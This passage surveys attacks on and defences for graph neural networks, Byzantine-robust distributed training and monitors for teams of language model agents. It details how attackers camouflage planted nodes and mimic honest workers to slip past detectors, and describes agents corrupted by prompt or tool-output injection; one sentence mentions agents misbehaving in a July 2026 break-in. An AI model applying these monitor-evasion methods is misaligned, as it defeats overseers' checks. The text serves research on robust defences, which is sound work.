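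They therefore required the attack to preserve the degree distribution, the number of nodes with one link, two links and so on. In many real networks, the share of nodes with $d$ links is roughly proportional to $d^{-\alpha}$. Nettack estimates $\alpha$ before and after a change and rejects the change if a likelihood-ratio test shows that the two networks could not plausibly come from the same distribution. A similar rule preserves which features tend to occur together.

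The rule about links hardly limits the attacker. Changing a few links barely affects a distribution over thousands of nodes, and the distribution doesn't show whether a link joins two nodes that belong together. Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, left the rule out of their tests, partly because earlier work had found that it made almost no difference to an attack's success. Alvisi and colleagues' copied Facebook network also matched the honest distribution of friend counts, without any disadvantage to the attacker.

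### Planted nodes that stand out

An attacker usually needs control over other people's accounts to change existing links, but not to add new accounts. *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for a simplified GNN without defences, planting nodes can do at least as much damage as changing links, with no more changes. Where an attacker who changes links would connect a target to an existing node, one who plants nodes can put a new node between the two, give it features that have the same effect, and then adjust those features to do more damage.

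These adjustments also make the planted node conspicuous. Each one pushes its features towards whatever makes the GNN misclassify the target, and so away from the target's own features. Chen and colleagues measured the result with a node's homophily, its similarity to its neighbours:

$$h_u=\mathrm{sim}(r_u,X_u),\qquad r_u=\sum_{j\in N(u)}\frac{X_j}{\sqrt{d_j}\sqrt{d_u}}.$$

Here $X_u$ holds the features of node $u$, $N(u)$ is the set of its neighbours, $d_u$ is its number of links, and sim is usually cosine similarity. The sum $r_u$ combines the neighbours' features, with less weight for neighbours that have many links. After the attack, the network contained a group of nodes with much lower homophily than any honest group.

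A simple defence is to remove links between dissimilar nodes before the GNN combines their features. In a network where honest neighbours are alike, cutting every link with a similarity of zero or less can remove all the planted links and few honest ones. On Cora, a network of scientific papers, a GNN with the best pruning defence classified 86% of papers correctly without an attack and 83% under the most damaging of five attacks.

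### The price of staying hidden

Chen and colleagues then gave the attacker a reason to care about resemblance. An ordinary attack chooses the planted nodes and their links to minimise a loss $L_{\text{attack}}$, which is lower when the GNN makes worse mistakes. The new attack minimises

$$L_{\text{attack}}(G')-\lambda\,C,\qquad C=\frac{1}{|V_p|}\sum_{u\in V_p}h_u,$$

where $G'$ is the network after the attack and $V_p$ is the set of planted nodes. $C$ is therefore the planted nodes' average homophily. The weight $\lambda$ is the price of staying hidden, meaning how much damage the attacker will give up for one more unit of homophily.

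For example, suppose the attacker can plant either a node that does 5 units of damage and has a homophily of −0.5, or one that does 3 units and has a homophily of 0.6. With $\lambda=1$, the first scores 5 − 0.5 = 4.5 and the second 3 + 0.6 = 3.6, so the attacker chooses the first, more conspicuous node. With $\lambda=2$, they score 4.0 and 4.2, so it chooses the second. If each node has one link and the defence cuts links with a similarity below zero, the conspicuous node loses its only link and does no damage.

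The researchers tested this on six networks and 38 models, from ordinary GNNs to heavily defended ones. The table gives the accuracy of the best pruning defence under the most damaging attack of each type. The last column shows the accuracy of a classifier that ignores links.

| Network | No attack | Attack without the homophily term | Attack with it | Classifier that ignores links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
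| Cora | 86% | 83% | 42% | 62% |
| Citeseer | 75% | 75% | 61% | 66% |
| Computers | 93% | 85% | 75% | 84% |
| Arxiv | 71% | 64% | 46% | 52% |
| Aminer | 63% | 49% | 23% | 33% |
| Reddit | 94% | 91% | 47% | 71% |

The attacker targeted chosen nodes in Aminer and Reddit, and tried to cause as many errors as possible in each of the other four networks. In all six, the pruning defences were less accurate than a classifier that ignored the links.

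The most heavily defended models combined robust designs with extra safeguards, such as training on attacked examples. Under attack, their best accuracy fell from 87% to 75% on Cora and from 97% to 85% on Reddit, but from 67% to 29% on Aminer.

As $\lambda$ rose and the planted nodes resembled their neighbours more closely, the attacks did slightly less damage to an ordinary GNN and more to the pruning defences. Averaged over all 38 models, adding the homophily term lowered accuracy by a further 0 to 10 percentage points, depending on the attack and network, with a median of about 3.5. An attacker that doesn't know whether it faces a defence therefore usually gains by adding the term, but much less than one would expect from the table.

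### Matching whole neighbourhoods

Outlier detectors can still find planted nodes that resemble their neighbours. In *Adversarial Camouflage for Node Injection Attack on Graphs*, Tao, Cao and colleagues (2022) ran five standard detectors on nodes planted in a network of Amazon products. The detectors found 98% of the nodes planted by an attack called G-NIA, and 91% when the attack used Chen and colleagues' homophily term.

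With another attack, the homophily term made the planted nodes more unusual. Their average distance from the most similar honest node rose from 3.5 to 10.9, compared with 0.7 for honest nodes. One likely reason is that cosine similarity compares only the directions of two feature vectors, so a node can match its neighbours' direction with far larger values.

Tao and colleagues' own method, CANA, tries to match the distribution of whole neighbourhoods, each made up of a node, its neighbours and their neighbours. It trains a second GNN, called the discriminator, to tell the neighbourhoods of planted nodes from those of honest ones. The attacker then adjusts its nodes to fool both the discriminator and the GNN under attack, and the two sides take turns improving. The attacker minimises

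$$L_{\text{attack}}+\alpha L_{\text{camouflage}}+\beta L_{\text{diversity}}.$$

The camouflage loss is high when the discriminator identifies the planted nodes, so $\alpha$ controls how much weight is given to staying hidden, as $\lambda$ did. The diversity loss keeps the planted nodes from being too similar to each other.

The next table shows the average share of target nodes that a GNN misclassified when one of the five detectors or one of two other defences protected it.

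| Network | No attack | G-NIA | G-NIA with the homophily term | G-NIA with CANA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon products | 24% | 26% | 25% | 51% |
| Reddit posts | 10% | 12% | 10% | 43% |
| Scientific papers | 31% | 33% | 34% | 35% |

On the Amazon network, G-NIA alone caused about 99% of the targets to be misclassified when there was no defence. Adding CANA restored much of the effect that the defences had removed on that network, but hardly any on the network of papers.

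CANA also did worse than the homophily term against GNNGuard, a defence that prunes dissimilar neighbours and that the homophily term was designed to evade. On Reddit, a third attack, PGD, caused a 52% error rate against GNNGuard with the homophily term and 35% with CANA. When $\alpha$ was set too high, CANA's planted nodes became so ordinary that they did less damage.

Two features of the test favoured CANA. The attacker planted one node for every target, and 20% of the network's nodes were targets, so it added 2,099 nodes to the Amazon network's 10,494. A platform would probably notice such growth whatever the new accounts looked like. The outlier detectors also never trained on CANA's nodes, even though CANA had trained against a discriminator. Its planted nodes on the Amazon network were still about twice as far from their nearest honest node as honest nodes were from theirs, and a detector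 trained on them could have used that difference.

Tao and colleagues suggest that an attacker who doesn't know whether a defence exists could first plant 1% of its nodes without camouflage. If those nodes succeed, the attacker can skip the camouflage for the rest and do more damage. An operator could in principle exploit this by letting a few uncamouflaged nodes through and watching what the attacker does next, though the researchers didn't test that.

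### Starting from a copy of the victim

Both methods above train a substitute for the GNN under attack, and they work only if what fools the substitute also fools the GNN. *Query-Based and Unnoticeable Graph Injection Attack from Neighborhood Perspective* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduces an attack, QUGIA, that queries the real GNN instead. QUGIA links a planted node to a victim and to some of the victim's neighbours, and first gives the planted node an exact copy of the victim's features. It then moves a fixed number of those features to their highest or lowest possible value, whichever is farther away, and checks how the GNN's scores change. It keeps the changes that help the attack and gradually learns which features matter most.

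The victim usually resembles its neighbours, so a near-copy of the victim does too. The attack starts with this resemblance, so its objective doesn't need a term for it.

The researchers compared attacks that added 5% more nodes to six networks. The figures below show the GNNs' accuracy after each attack, averaged over the six networks. The researchers apparently counted only nodes that the GNNs had classified correctly before the attack.

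| Attack | Ordinary GNNs | GNNs with pruning defences |
|---|---|---|
| AGIA, an attack from Chen and colleagues | 90% | 99% |
| AGIA with the homophily term | 91% | 89% |
| QUGIA | 80% | 80% |

QUGIA did equal damage with and without pruning, so evading the defence barely weakened its attack here. The comparison didn't disadvantage AGIA, since its surrogate model had the same design as the GNN under attack.

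The attack was weaker when it added fewer nodes. At only 1%, accuracy stayed between 94% and 97%. One ordinary GNN, APPNP, resisted all the planted-node attacks unusually well, probably because it carries each node's original features through every round of averaging. On one version of Citeseer, QUGIA lowered the similarity of a small group of nodes from about 0.9 to about 0.7, which a sensitive monitor might notice.

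Liu and colleagues tested only defences that remove links between dissimilar nodes. A planted node that starts as a copy and changes only a few features is an obvious target for a monitor that looks for near-duplicates. QUGIA also needs the GNN's scores after every trial. On a live platform, the attacker would have to keep editing its accounts and reading those scores, and an operator can make this much harder by hiding the scores.

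### Why tests against fixed attacks mislead

On Cora, the pruning defences looked almost perfect until the attacker's objective rewarded planted nodes for resembling their neighbours, at which point the defences' accuracy halved. The first test couldn't reveal this weakness because its attacker's objective didn't reward resemblance.

Mujkanovic and colleagues found that researchers had tested nearly all published defences only against fixed attacks, which take no account of the defence. They surveyed 49 defences for GNNs, chose seven popular ones of different types before running any experiments, and designed an adaptive attack for each. These attacks changed links between existing nodes rather than planting new ones, but defences against planted nodes also need to be tested against adaptive attacks.

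The researchers measured robustness by increasing the number of changed links and plotting how the GNN's accuracy fell. For attacks on a whole network, the measure was the area between this curve and the accuracy of a classifier that ignores links. A larger area means the links stay useful under stronger attacks. Measured robustness was about 40% lower on average under the adaptive attacks than under attacks designed for an undefended GNN. Almost half of the defences did worse than an undefended GNN, and most of the others did little better.

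Some defences were easy to beat. Jaccard-GCN removes links between nodes that share too few features, so the adaptive attacker considered only links that would pass this filter. The researchers had this attack working in about half an hour. SVD-GCN keeps only the strongest patterns in the network, which removes most of the links that ordinary attacks add. The researchers took three days to beat it, using an attack that added links to nodes that already had many, so that the changes became part of those patterns. On Cora ML, another version of the paper network, changing 2% of the links cut SVD-GCN's accuracy to below 24%.

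A larger collection of fixed attacks doesn't solve the problem. Mujkanovic and colleagues published their altered networks as a minimum test for new defences, but warned that SVD-GCN would have partly passed it if the collection had contained only attacks designed for other defences. Attackers concentrate on links between dissimilar nodes only when they have no reason to avoid them, though *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* still describes such links as where attacks concentrate.

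One objection is that adaptive tests assume an unrealistically well-informed attacker. The attacks in this section make very different assumptions:

| Attack | What it changes | What it knows about the network | What it knows about the GNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nettack (Zügner and colleagues) | Links and features of existing nodes | Everything by default, though it also works with less | Can use a simplified stand-in |
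| Homophily term (Chen and colleagues) | Adds nodes | Features, links and some labels | Nothing, so it trains a stand-in |
| CANA (Tao and colleagues) | Adds nodes | Features, links and enough labels to train a stand-in | Only its inputs and outputs |
| QUGIA (Liu and colleagues) | Adds nodes | Features, links and labels | Its scores after every trial |
| Adaptive tests (Mujkanovic and colleagues) | Links between existing nodes | Everything | Everything, including the defence |

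Mujkanovic and colleagues agree that a real attacker is unlikely to know everything, and say that weaker tests are therefore also relevant. But Chen and colleagues' attacker beat defences it had never seen, and only had to guess that a defence might look for dissimilar neighbours. Keeping a monitor secret therefore gives little protection if it uses a well-known idea. All five attackers did, however, have a detailed view of the network, which a fraudster on a commercial platform often lacks.

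### Training on attacks

Defenders can also adapt through adversarial training, in which they attack the GNN while it is learning and teach it to give the right answers anyway. For a long time, this gave disappointing results against attacks that change links. In *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks*, Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023) attributed part of the problem to how earlier work had set up the learning task. They got much better results with GNNs that learn how far information should spread through the network.

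Foth, Gosch and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers*, extended this to graph transformers, a newer design in which each node can draw on any other node and the model learns how much weight to give each one. In one task, the model had to recognise fake news from the tree of users who had retweeted it. The attacker, who knew everything about the model, added users from other retweet trees, with their real features, and had to keep the result a valid tree.

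Each planted user had exactly the same features as an honest one, so it could look odd only because of where it appeared. Changes equal to 2% of a tree's links could halve a model's accuracy. In one of the two datasets, where the average tree had 131 users, that meant adding only two or three. Some transformers were more fragile than an older GNN, though the transformer SAN was surprisingly robust.

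Graphormer was one of the most fragile transformers until adversarial training made it far more robust than an older GNN, which barely improved with the same training. Foth and colleagues attribute this to the transformer's ability to learn which nodes to ignore, whereas the older GNN combines neighbours by a fixed rule. The test used the same kind of attack as the training, so it doesn't show how robust Graphormer would be against other kinds.

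### Guarantees that don't depend on appearance

*Key Principles of Graph Machine Learning* (2026) notes that most defences for GNNs are still rules of thumb aimed at particular attacks, with no guarantee against others. A robustness certificate provides a guarantee by proving that the GNN's answer for a given node can't change as long as the attacker makes no more than $r$ changes of a specified type. The proof holds whatever those changes look like, so perfect mimicry doesn't help the attacker. FRAUDAR's limit on hidden reviews had the same advantage.

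*Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* (2025) describes two versions of PGNNCert, a certificate that covers planted nodes when attackers alter the network before the GNN learns from it. In tests with five links per planted node, the version designed for changes to nodes guaranteed more correct answers than any earlier method in the comparison, and its guarantee holds however many links each planted node has. The version designed for changes to links did worse than one of the earlier methods.

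*Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (Gosch, Chen and colleagues, 2026) addresses attackers who change links or training labels. Its method divides the links into separate groups, trains one GNN on each group, and has the GNNs vote. A fixed formula assigns each link to a group based on the features of the two nodes it joins, so one added or deleted link can affect only one vote. Suppose 100 GNNs vote on a paper's category, 70 for physics and 30 for biology. Each changed link can move at most one vote from physics to biology, which narrows the gap by two. The result therefore survives any 19 changes, and a 20th if ties go to physics.

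More groups allow stronger guarantees, but most networks have too few links and labels to divide into many groups. On Cora ML, splitting the links into more than 50 groups left almost no connections in each group. The GNNs behaved like classifiers that ignore links. Changes to links don't affect such classifiers, but the classifiers can't use the information the links contain. Splitting the labels into 80 groups lowered accuracy from 79% to about 40%, even before any attack.

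Gosch and colleagues' method predicts missing labels and likely links within each group from the remaining data, and trains the GNN on these predictions as well. This substantially improved the guarantees on several networks while keeping accuracy competitive. Each prediction uses only its own group's data, so a changed link still affects only one vote.

These guarantees don't cover planted nodes, because the method assumes that the list of nodes and their features is clean. They also cover few changes compared with simulated attacks. A vote among 281 GNNs cannot guarantee an answer against more than 140 changes, while CANA's attacker on the Amazon network could add about 6,300 links. Such guarantees are useful only if something else, such as the cost of opening an account, keeps the number of changes low.

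## Corrupted workers that copy honest ones in distributed training

Splitting a network's links into separate groups limits the damage one planted link can do. Distributed training, in which many machines train one model together, needs a similar limit on the damage one machine can do.

In distributed training, a central server sends the current model to machines called workers. Each worker uses its own data to calculate how every parameter (adjustable number) in the model should change to reduce the model's errors, and sends these changes back as an update. The server averages the updates, applies the average to the model and starts the next round. In federated learning, the workers are phones, hospitals or companies that keep their data private, so the server can't check whether an update came from real data.

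A Byzantine worker may send any update. The name comes from a 1982 paper by Leslie Lamport and colleagues about generals who must agree on a plan although some may be traitors. One Byzantine worker can control a plain average if it knows what the others are sending. For example, if nine honest workers each send 1 for some parameter, a Byzantine worker can make the average −5 by sending −59, because (9 − 59)/10 = −5. In *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (2017), Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues proved that the same is true of any weighted sum in which every worker has a nonzero weight.

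### Replacing the average

Robust aggregation combines workers' updates in a way that limits the effect of a corrupted minority. The simplest rule is the coordinate-wise median, which takes the middle value for each parameter separately. The geometric median treats each update as a point and finds the location with the smallest total distance to all of them.

Krum, the rule that Blanchard and colleagues proposed, scores each worker's update and keeps only the one with the lowest score. If there are $n$ workers, of whom up to $f$ may be Byzantine, an update's score is the sum of its squared distances to the $n-f-2$ nearest other updates.

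When Krum scores an update, it ignores the updates farthest from it, because two Byzantine workers could otherwise exploit them. Suppose eight honest workers send values near 0 and one Byzantine worker sends 1,000. A second Byzantine worker sends 111, which is about the average of all ten values. A rule that selected the value with the smallest total squared distance to all the others would choose 111, because the average minimizes that total. Krum counts only the distances to the six nearest values. Each honest value has seven others close to it, so Krum selects an honest one.

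All three rules compare workers' updates and favour those near the majority. They work well against a worker that sends −59 when everyone else sends 1, but a Byzantine worker can respond by sending a value closer to the others.

### Why the majority must be honest

A rule's breakdown point is the smallest share of bad inputs that can push its result arbitrarily far. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) gives it as zero for the average and one half for the median. With 25 workers, the median is the 13th value in sorted order. If 12 Byzantine workers all send enormous values, the median is still an honest worker's value, but with 13 Byzantine workers it can be one of theirs.

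A smaller Byzantine minority can shift the median less. *Giskard* (2026), which describes a median-based method for large decentralised networks, proves a limit on this shift. If 5 of 25 workers are Byzantine, the median always lies between the 8th and 13th of the 20 honest values, apart from a small rounding error.

No rule for combining workers' updates can work without an honest majority. If half the workers send 0 and the other half send 1, the server receives the same values whichever half is honest. If most agents misbehave, as happened in the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI agents, taking the median makes the misbehaviour look normal.

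An honest majority keeps the median within the range of honest values, but the median may still move the parameter in the wrong direction. *Fall of Empires* (2019) gives an example with three honest values, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, whose average is 0.1. Two Byzantine workers send −4 and −2. The median of all five is −0.1, which is an honest value but has the opposite sign from the honest average.

Even when every worker is honest, the median also needs about 57% more workers than the average to reach the same precision, assuming normally distributed values.

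### Small biases inside the honest spread

*A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) showed that Byzantine workers can do a lot of harm without sending extreme updates, contrary to what early defences assumed. The attackers use only the data on the corrupted machines to estimate the mean and standard deviation of the honest updates to each parameter. They then all send the mean plus a fixed number of standard deviations.

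Suppose 24 of 50 workers are Byzantine. For their shared value to become the median, two honest workers must have values beyond it. Baruch and colleagues calculated that the Byzantine workers could shift their value by up to 1.75 standard deviations, but this treats all 50 workers as honest. With 26 honest workers, two on average have values more than about 1.4 standard deviations above the mean, so the Byzantine workers can still shift theirs substantially.

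The test of the attack used 51 workers and CIFAR10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Without an attack, the model reached 59.6% accuracy. In the attack, about 20% of the workers shifted every parameter by one standard deviation.

| Rule | Fall in accuracy | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 28% | about 43% |
| Trimmed mean (drops extreme values, then averages) | 45% | about 33% |
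| Bulyan (combines Krum with a trimmed mean) | 52% | about 29% |
| Krum | 66% | about 20% |

The last column assumes that the drops in accuracy are relative to 59.6%, as Krum's must be. The attack therefore roughly halved the accuracy of the defended models and did less damage to the undefended one. If 20% of workers shift their updates by one standard deviation, a plain average moves by only 0.2 standard deviations, whereas Krum can select a Byzantine update and apply the full shift.

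Krum selects a Byzantine update because it favors updates with small squared distances to their nearest neighbors. Two honest updates differ randomly in each of the model's roughly one million parameters, so their squared distance averages twice the honest variance per parameter. A Byzantine update shifted by one standard deviation from the honest mean is, on average, just as far from an honest update. But the Byzantine updates are identical, and the zero distances between them give them the lowest score.

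The attack works better when honest workers disagree more. In a test where every worker shifted by one standard deviation, accuracy fell from 96% to 82% on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and from 60% to 21% on CIFAR10. Baruch and colleagues attribute the larger drop on CIFAR10 to its being a harder task, on which honest workers agree less about how to change the model.

Small shifts can also plant a backdoor without ruining the model. In a test on MNIST, 24% of workers were Byzantine and used shifts of at most 0.2 standard deviations to make the model read any image with a bright square in one corner as a zero. Under the three robust rules, the backdoor worked at least 99.9% of the time, and accuracy on normal images fell by less than one percentage point. Under plain averaging, it worked only 37% of the time, though a stronger version of the attack succeeded there too.

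### Copying one honest worker

A Byzantine worker can avoid even these small deviations by sending exactly what an honest worker sends. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) call this the mimic attack in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*. All the Byzantine workers copy the same honest worker, so the server receives only updates that honest workers produced.

The harm comes from counting one worker's data too often. If 5 of 25 workers copy the same honest worker, that worker's update has a weight of 6/25, or 24%, in a plain average, while the update from each of the other 19 honest workers has a weight of 4%.

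Rules based on the median can magnify this distortion. Suppose 10 of the 20 honest workers send 1 for some parameter and the other 10 send −1, so the honest average is 0. If five corrupted workers copy a worker that sent 1, the plain average rises to 0.2, but the median becomes 1 because 15 of the 25 workers now send 1. If honest workers sent 1 or −1 at random for every parameter, the median would match the copied worker's value on about 92% of parameters. Without the copies, it would match on about 50% and be tied on another 18%.

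Krum is even more vulnerable. With 25 workers, 5 of them Byzantine, it scores each update by adding up the distances to its 18 nearest neighbors, then selects the update with the lowest score. If all 5 Byzantine workers copy the same honest worker, five of those distances are zero for the copied update. If all honest updates are equally far apart, the copied update's score is 13/18 of any other honest update's, so Krum selects it every round.

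The attackers could copy any honest worker, but some choices do more damage. In the attack described by Karimireddy and colleagues, the corrupted workers first watch the honest updates for about one pass through the training data and find the direction in which they vary most. They then copy a worker whose updates lie far out in that direction. This requires access to other workers' updates, which a real attacker may not have.

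The researchers tested the attack on MNIST with 20 honest workers and 5 that copied honest ones. In one version, every honest worker had a random mixture of digits. In the other, they sorted the images by digit before dividing them up, so most workers had images of only one or two digits.

| Rule | Accuracy with similar data | Accuracy with unlike data |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 93.2% | 92.7% |
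| Krum | 90.4% | 37.3% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 90.8% | 64.3% |
| Geometric median | 92.9% | 78.9% |
| Centred clipping | 93.2% | 91.5% |

When workers had similar data, the copied update resembled the others, so its extra weight made little difference. When their data differed, the model learned too much about the copied worker's digits and too little about the other digits. Plain averaging still performed almost as well because it gave every digit some weight.

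An attacker that copies an honest worker's updates can reduce the influence of other workers' data on the model, but it can't plant a backdoor this way, because honest updates don't contain one.

Karimireddy and colleagues argue that a server can't filter out the copies because they are indistinguishable from a real worker's update. But a server could detect six identical updates and count them as one, which would cancel the attack without identifying the honest one. The attackers could respond by adding enough noise to make each copy look like an update from another worker with similar data. A server that discounted those would also discount honest workers that have similar data.

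The same rules can underweight honest workers even when nobody attacks. In another test, the most common digit had about 500 times as many images as the rarest. When the workers held different data and none were Byzantine, averaging reached 98.8% accuracy, but the coordinate-wise median reached only 80.4% and the geometric median 82.6%, because both medians gave little weight to the workers with rare digits.

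Centred clipping avoids this by keeping every worker's update and limiting its size. It starts from a guess $v$, usually based on the previous round, and computes

$$v+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-v)\min\!\left(1,\frac{\tau}{\|x_i-v\|}\right),$$

where $x_i$ is the update from worker $i$. No worker can move the result by more than $\tau/n$, and an unusual honest worker still counts. But the operator has to choose $\tau$, and the best value depends on how much honest workers differ. *Byzantines can also Learn from History* (2022) later got past centred clipping with an attack designed around the reference point that the server broadcasts to its workers.

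### Mixing updates before combining them

Copying works because honest updates differ, so one remedy is to make the inputs more alike before applying a robust rule. In Karimireddy and colleagues' bucketing method, the server randomly divides the workers into small groups and averages the updates in each group. It then applies Krum or a median to the group averages. With groups of $s$ workers, the variance among honest averages falls by a factor of $s$.

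The drawback of grouping workers is that one Byzantine worker can spoil a whole group. If 5 of 25 workers are Byzantine, pairing the workers makes 13 groups (one with a single member), and up to 5 of them (38%) may contain a Byzantine worker. Groups of three reduce the total to 9, of which up to 5 (56%) may be spoiled, more than a median can tolerate.

When workers had different kinds of data, using pairs raised accuracy under the mimic attack from 37% to 53% for Krum, from 64% to 79% for the coordinate-wise median, and from 79% to 91% for the geometric median.

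Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, found that bucketing was much less reliable against other attacks. They proposed replacing each update with the average of the $n-f$ updates closest to it, including itself. This mixes honest updates without relying on chance, but comparing every pair of updates is slow when there are many workers.

They compared the two methods on MNIST with 17 workers, 4 of them Byzantine, and data that differed greatly between workers. The table gives the accuracy under the mimic attack and under whichever of five attacks did the most damage.

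| Rule | Mimic: alone | Mimic: bucketing | Mimic: neighbour mixing | Worst attack: alone | Worst attack: bucketing | Worst attack: neighbour mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 87% | 95% | 98% | 10% | 36% | 70% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 64% | 94% | 97% | 19% | 43% | 75% |
| Geometric median | 97% | 98% | 97% | 58% | 40% | 75% |

Without mixing, copying did much less damage to Krum and the geometric median in this test than in Karimireddy and colleagues' test, but it left the coordinate-wise median at 64% accuracy in both. The honest workers used momentum, which averages over time. The figures are the best accuracy at any point in training, which makes every method look better.

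Bucketing made the worst case worse for the geometric median. Against the small shifts from *A Little Is Enough*, accuracy fell from 92% without bucketing to 40% with it. Seventeen workers in pairs make nine groups, and four Byzantine workers can corrupt up to four of them, nearly half.

Mixing also becomes less effective as the share of Byzantine workers rises, according to *A Weighted Loss Approach to Robust Federated Learning under Data Heterogeneity* (Erbani, Ben Mokhtar and colleagues, 2025). The paper's method makes honest workers agree from the start. The server announces a target mixture of classes, and each worker reweights its own examples to match. If 90% of a hospital's scans are healthy and the target is 50%, each healthy scan gets a weight of 0.56 and each of the others a weight of 5.

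The reweighted updates are closer together, so a Byzantine update can't differ from them as much without being detected. But reweighting helps only with differences in how common each class is. It can't help workers that have no examples of some class, such as those in the MNIST tests that had only one kind of digit.

### Averaging each worker over time

The attack in *A Little Is Enough* repeats the same small bias every round. The square-root law limits the total bias an agent can hide from a monitor that adds up the agent's whole record. But Krum and the medians keep no record of earlier rounds, so the attacker can add the same bias for as long as training lasts.

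Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, proved that attackers can exploit any rule that ignores who sent which update. If shuffling the workers' names in each round doesn't change the rule's result, attackers can keep the model a fixed distance from the best one, however long training lasts. This is because, without names, a biased minority looks the same as honest noise that happens to be lopsided.

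Their remedy is momentum. Each honest worker sends a running average of its own updates,

$$m_t=\beta m_{t-1}+(1-\beta)g_t,$$

where $g_t$ is its new update and $\beta$ is usually about 0.9. If the noise is independent from round to round, this reduces its standard deviation to about 23% of what it was. A bias equal to one standard deviation of the original noise is then 4.4 standard deviations away from the honest average. To stay hidden, the attacker has to make its bias about 4.4 times smaller.

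Momentum works as a defense only if the Byzantine workers keep the same identities. If an attacker can corrupt different workers every round, or keep returning under new names, no rule can reach the best model. Karimireddy and colleagues suggest registering all participants beforehand.

Momentum also doesn't reduce lasting differences between honest workers. A hospital that treats mostly children will send unusual updates every round, and averaging its updates over time makes the difference clearer.

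### The error that no rule can remove

Those lasting differences put a limit on every robust rule. Suppose a share $\delta$ of the workers send $a$ for some parameter and the rest send 0. If everyone is honest, the right answer is the average, $\delta a$. If the unusual workers are Byzantine, the right answer is 0. The server receives the same updates in both cases, so whatever it answers will be wrong by at least $\delta a/2$ in one of them. When everyone is honest, the variance among workers is $\delta(1-\delta)a^2$. The squared error in the worse case is therefore at least

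$$\left(\frac{\delta a}{2}\right)^2=\frac{\delta}{4(1-\delta)}\times\text{honest variance}.$$

For small $\delta$, this is about a quarter of the corrupted share times the honest variance. Karimireddy and colleagues proved in their bucketing paper that the same kind of limit applies to the whole training process. More rounds don't help, because an honest worker with unusual data is unusual in every round, and a Byzantine worker can imitate such a worker.

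Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, measure how close particular rules come to the limit. They divide the worst-case squared error by the honest variance and show that no rule can get this ratio below $f/(n-2f)$ when $f$ of $n$ workers are Byzantine. With 25 workers, the minimum is 0.04 when one is Byzantine, 0.33 when five are, and 12 when twelve are.

They also gave the first proof that MultiKrum is robust. This version of Krum averages several low-scoring updates instead of selecting one, and practitioners usually prefer it. With 5 Byzantine workers among 25, their formulas put MultiKrum's ratio between 1.3 and 4.4 if it averages 20 updates, and Krum's between 1.5 and 7.8. Both are well above the minimum of 0.33.

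Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, separated the error caused by random noise from the error caused by differences between workers' data, and proved that momentum removes only the error from noise. Their experiments on MNIST, with 17 workers, were consistent with this. When workers had similar data but based each update on a single image, which makes updates noisy, momentum brought the robust rules close to plain averaging. When workers had very different data and little noise, momentum made almost no difference, and the robust rules stayed worse than averaging even without an attack. With four Byzantine workers, different data across workers and noisy updates, momentum helped but a gap remained.

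An exception arises when a model is large enough to fit every honest worker's data at once. The honest updates then all shrink towards zero as training approaches the best solution, so they become more alike and a Byzantine update stands out. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that training can reach the best solution in this case, provided that the differences between honest updates shrink fast enough relative to the share of Byzantine workers. They argue that most realistic models are large enough, and found that the differences shrank in larger networks, but only tested this on MNIST.

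### Attackers that don't coordinate

Most of these attacks assume that the Byzantine workers share information, which would be difficult on a large scale. Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026) point out in *XFED* that attacks typically need about 20% of the workers, or 200,000 phones in a system of a million. Keeping that many phones in contact would be expensive and might alert a firewall.

One attack needs no contact between the corrupted workers. Each corrupted worker calculates its honest update and then subtracts a step in the same direction. It bases the size of the step on how much the shared model changed in earlier rounds, which is a rough guide to how much honest workers differ. The corrupted workers all push against progress, so their effects add up. Each starts from its own data, so their updates aren't copies of each other.

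With 20% of the workers corrupted, the attack got past eight defences. This table shows by how many percentage points it reduced accuracy on CIFAR10, where models reached 80% to 87% without an attack.

| Rule | Accuracy lost (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Plain average | 77 |
| Trimmed mean | 51 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 26 |
| MultiKrum | 22 |
| FLTrust | 9 |

Averaging did worst against this attack but best against the small shifts in *A Little Is Enough*. The two attacks use different step sizes, and an operator who doesn't know which to expect can't choose a rule that is best against both.

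FLTrust held up because its server can check workers against trusted data, not only against each other. The server calculates its own update from a small trusted dataset and filters out workers whose updates point in a different direction from its own. The limit on robust rules assumes that the server has no such data.

Mouri and colleagues object that federated learning is meant to keep clients' data off the server. An operator could collect a separate trusted dataset, but it would have to represent the unusual honest workers too. If it contained no children's scans, the server could reject the children's hospital.

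## Monitors for teams of language model agents

Workers in distributed training send numbers, which a server can compare directly. Language model agents send each other text, so a monitor has to turn their messages into numbers before it can compare them.

A language model agent is a language model with an assigned role, a memory and tools such as web search. Developers often combine several agents into a team that works on a question over several rounds. After the first round, each agent reads some of the others' messages before answering again. The agents can then correct each other's mistakes, but one corrupted agent can also mislead the others into repeating its claims.

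### From messages to a graph

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe an early monitor for such teams in *G-Safeguard*. A sentence encoder converts each message into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. Each agent is a node in a graph, and the node's features are the embedding of what the agent has written so far. Links run from each agent to the agents that read its messages, and the links' features are the embeddings of those messages.

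G-Safeguard uses a graph neural network to estimate the probability that each agent is corrupted, based on the agent's own features and those of the agents whose messages it reads. After every round, G-Safeguard cuts the outgoing links of the agents it flags, so no other agent reads their messages in the next round.

The researchers train the GNN on conversations where they know which agents are corrupted. These conversations cover three types of attack: misleading instructions in an agent's prompt, hostile instructions in a tool's output, and false information in an agent's memory.

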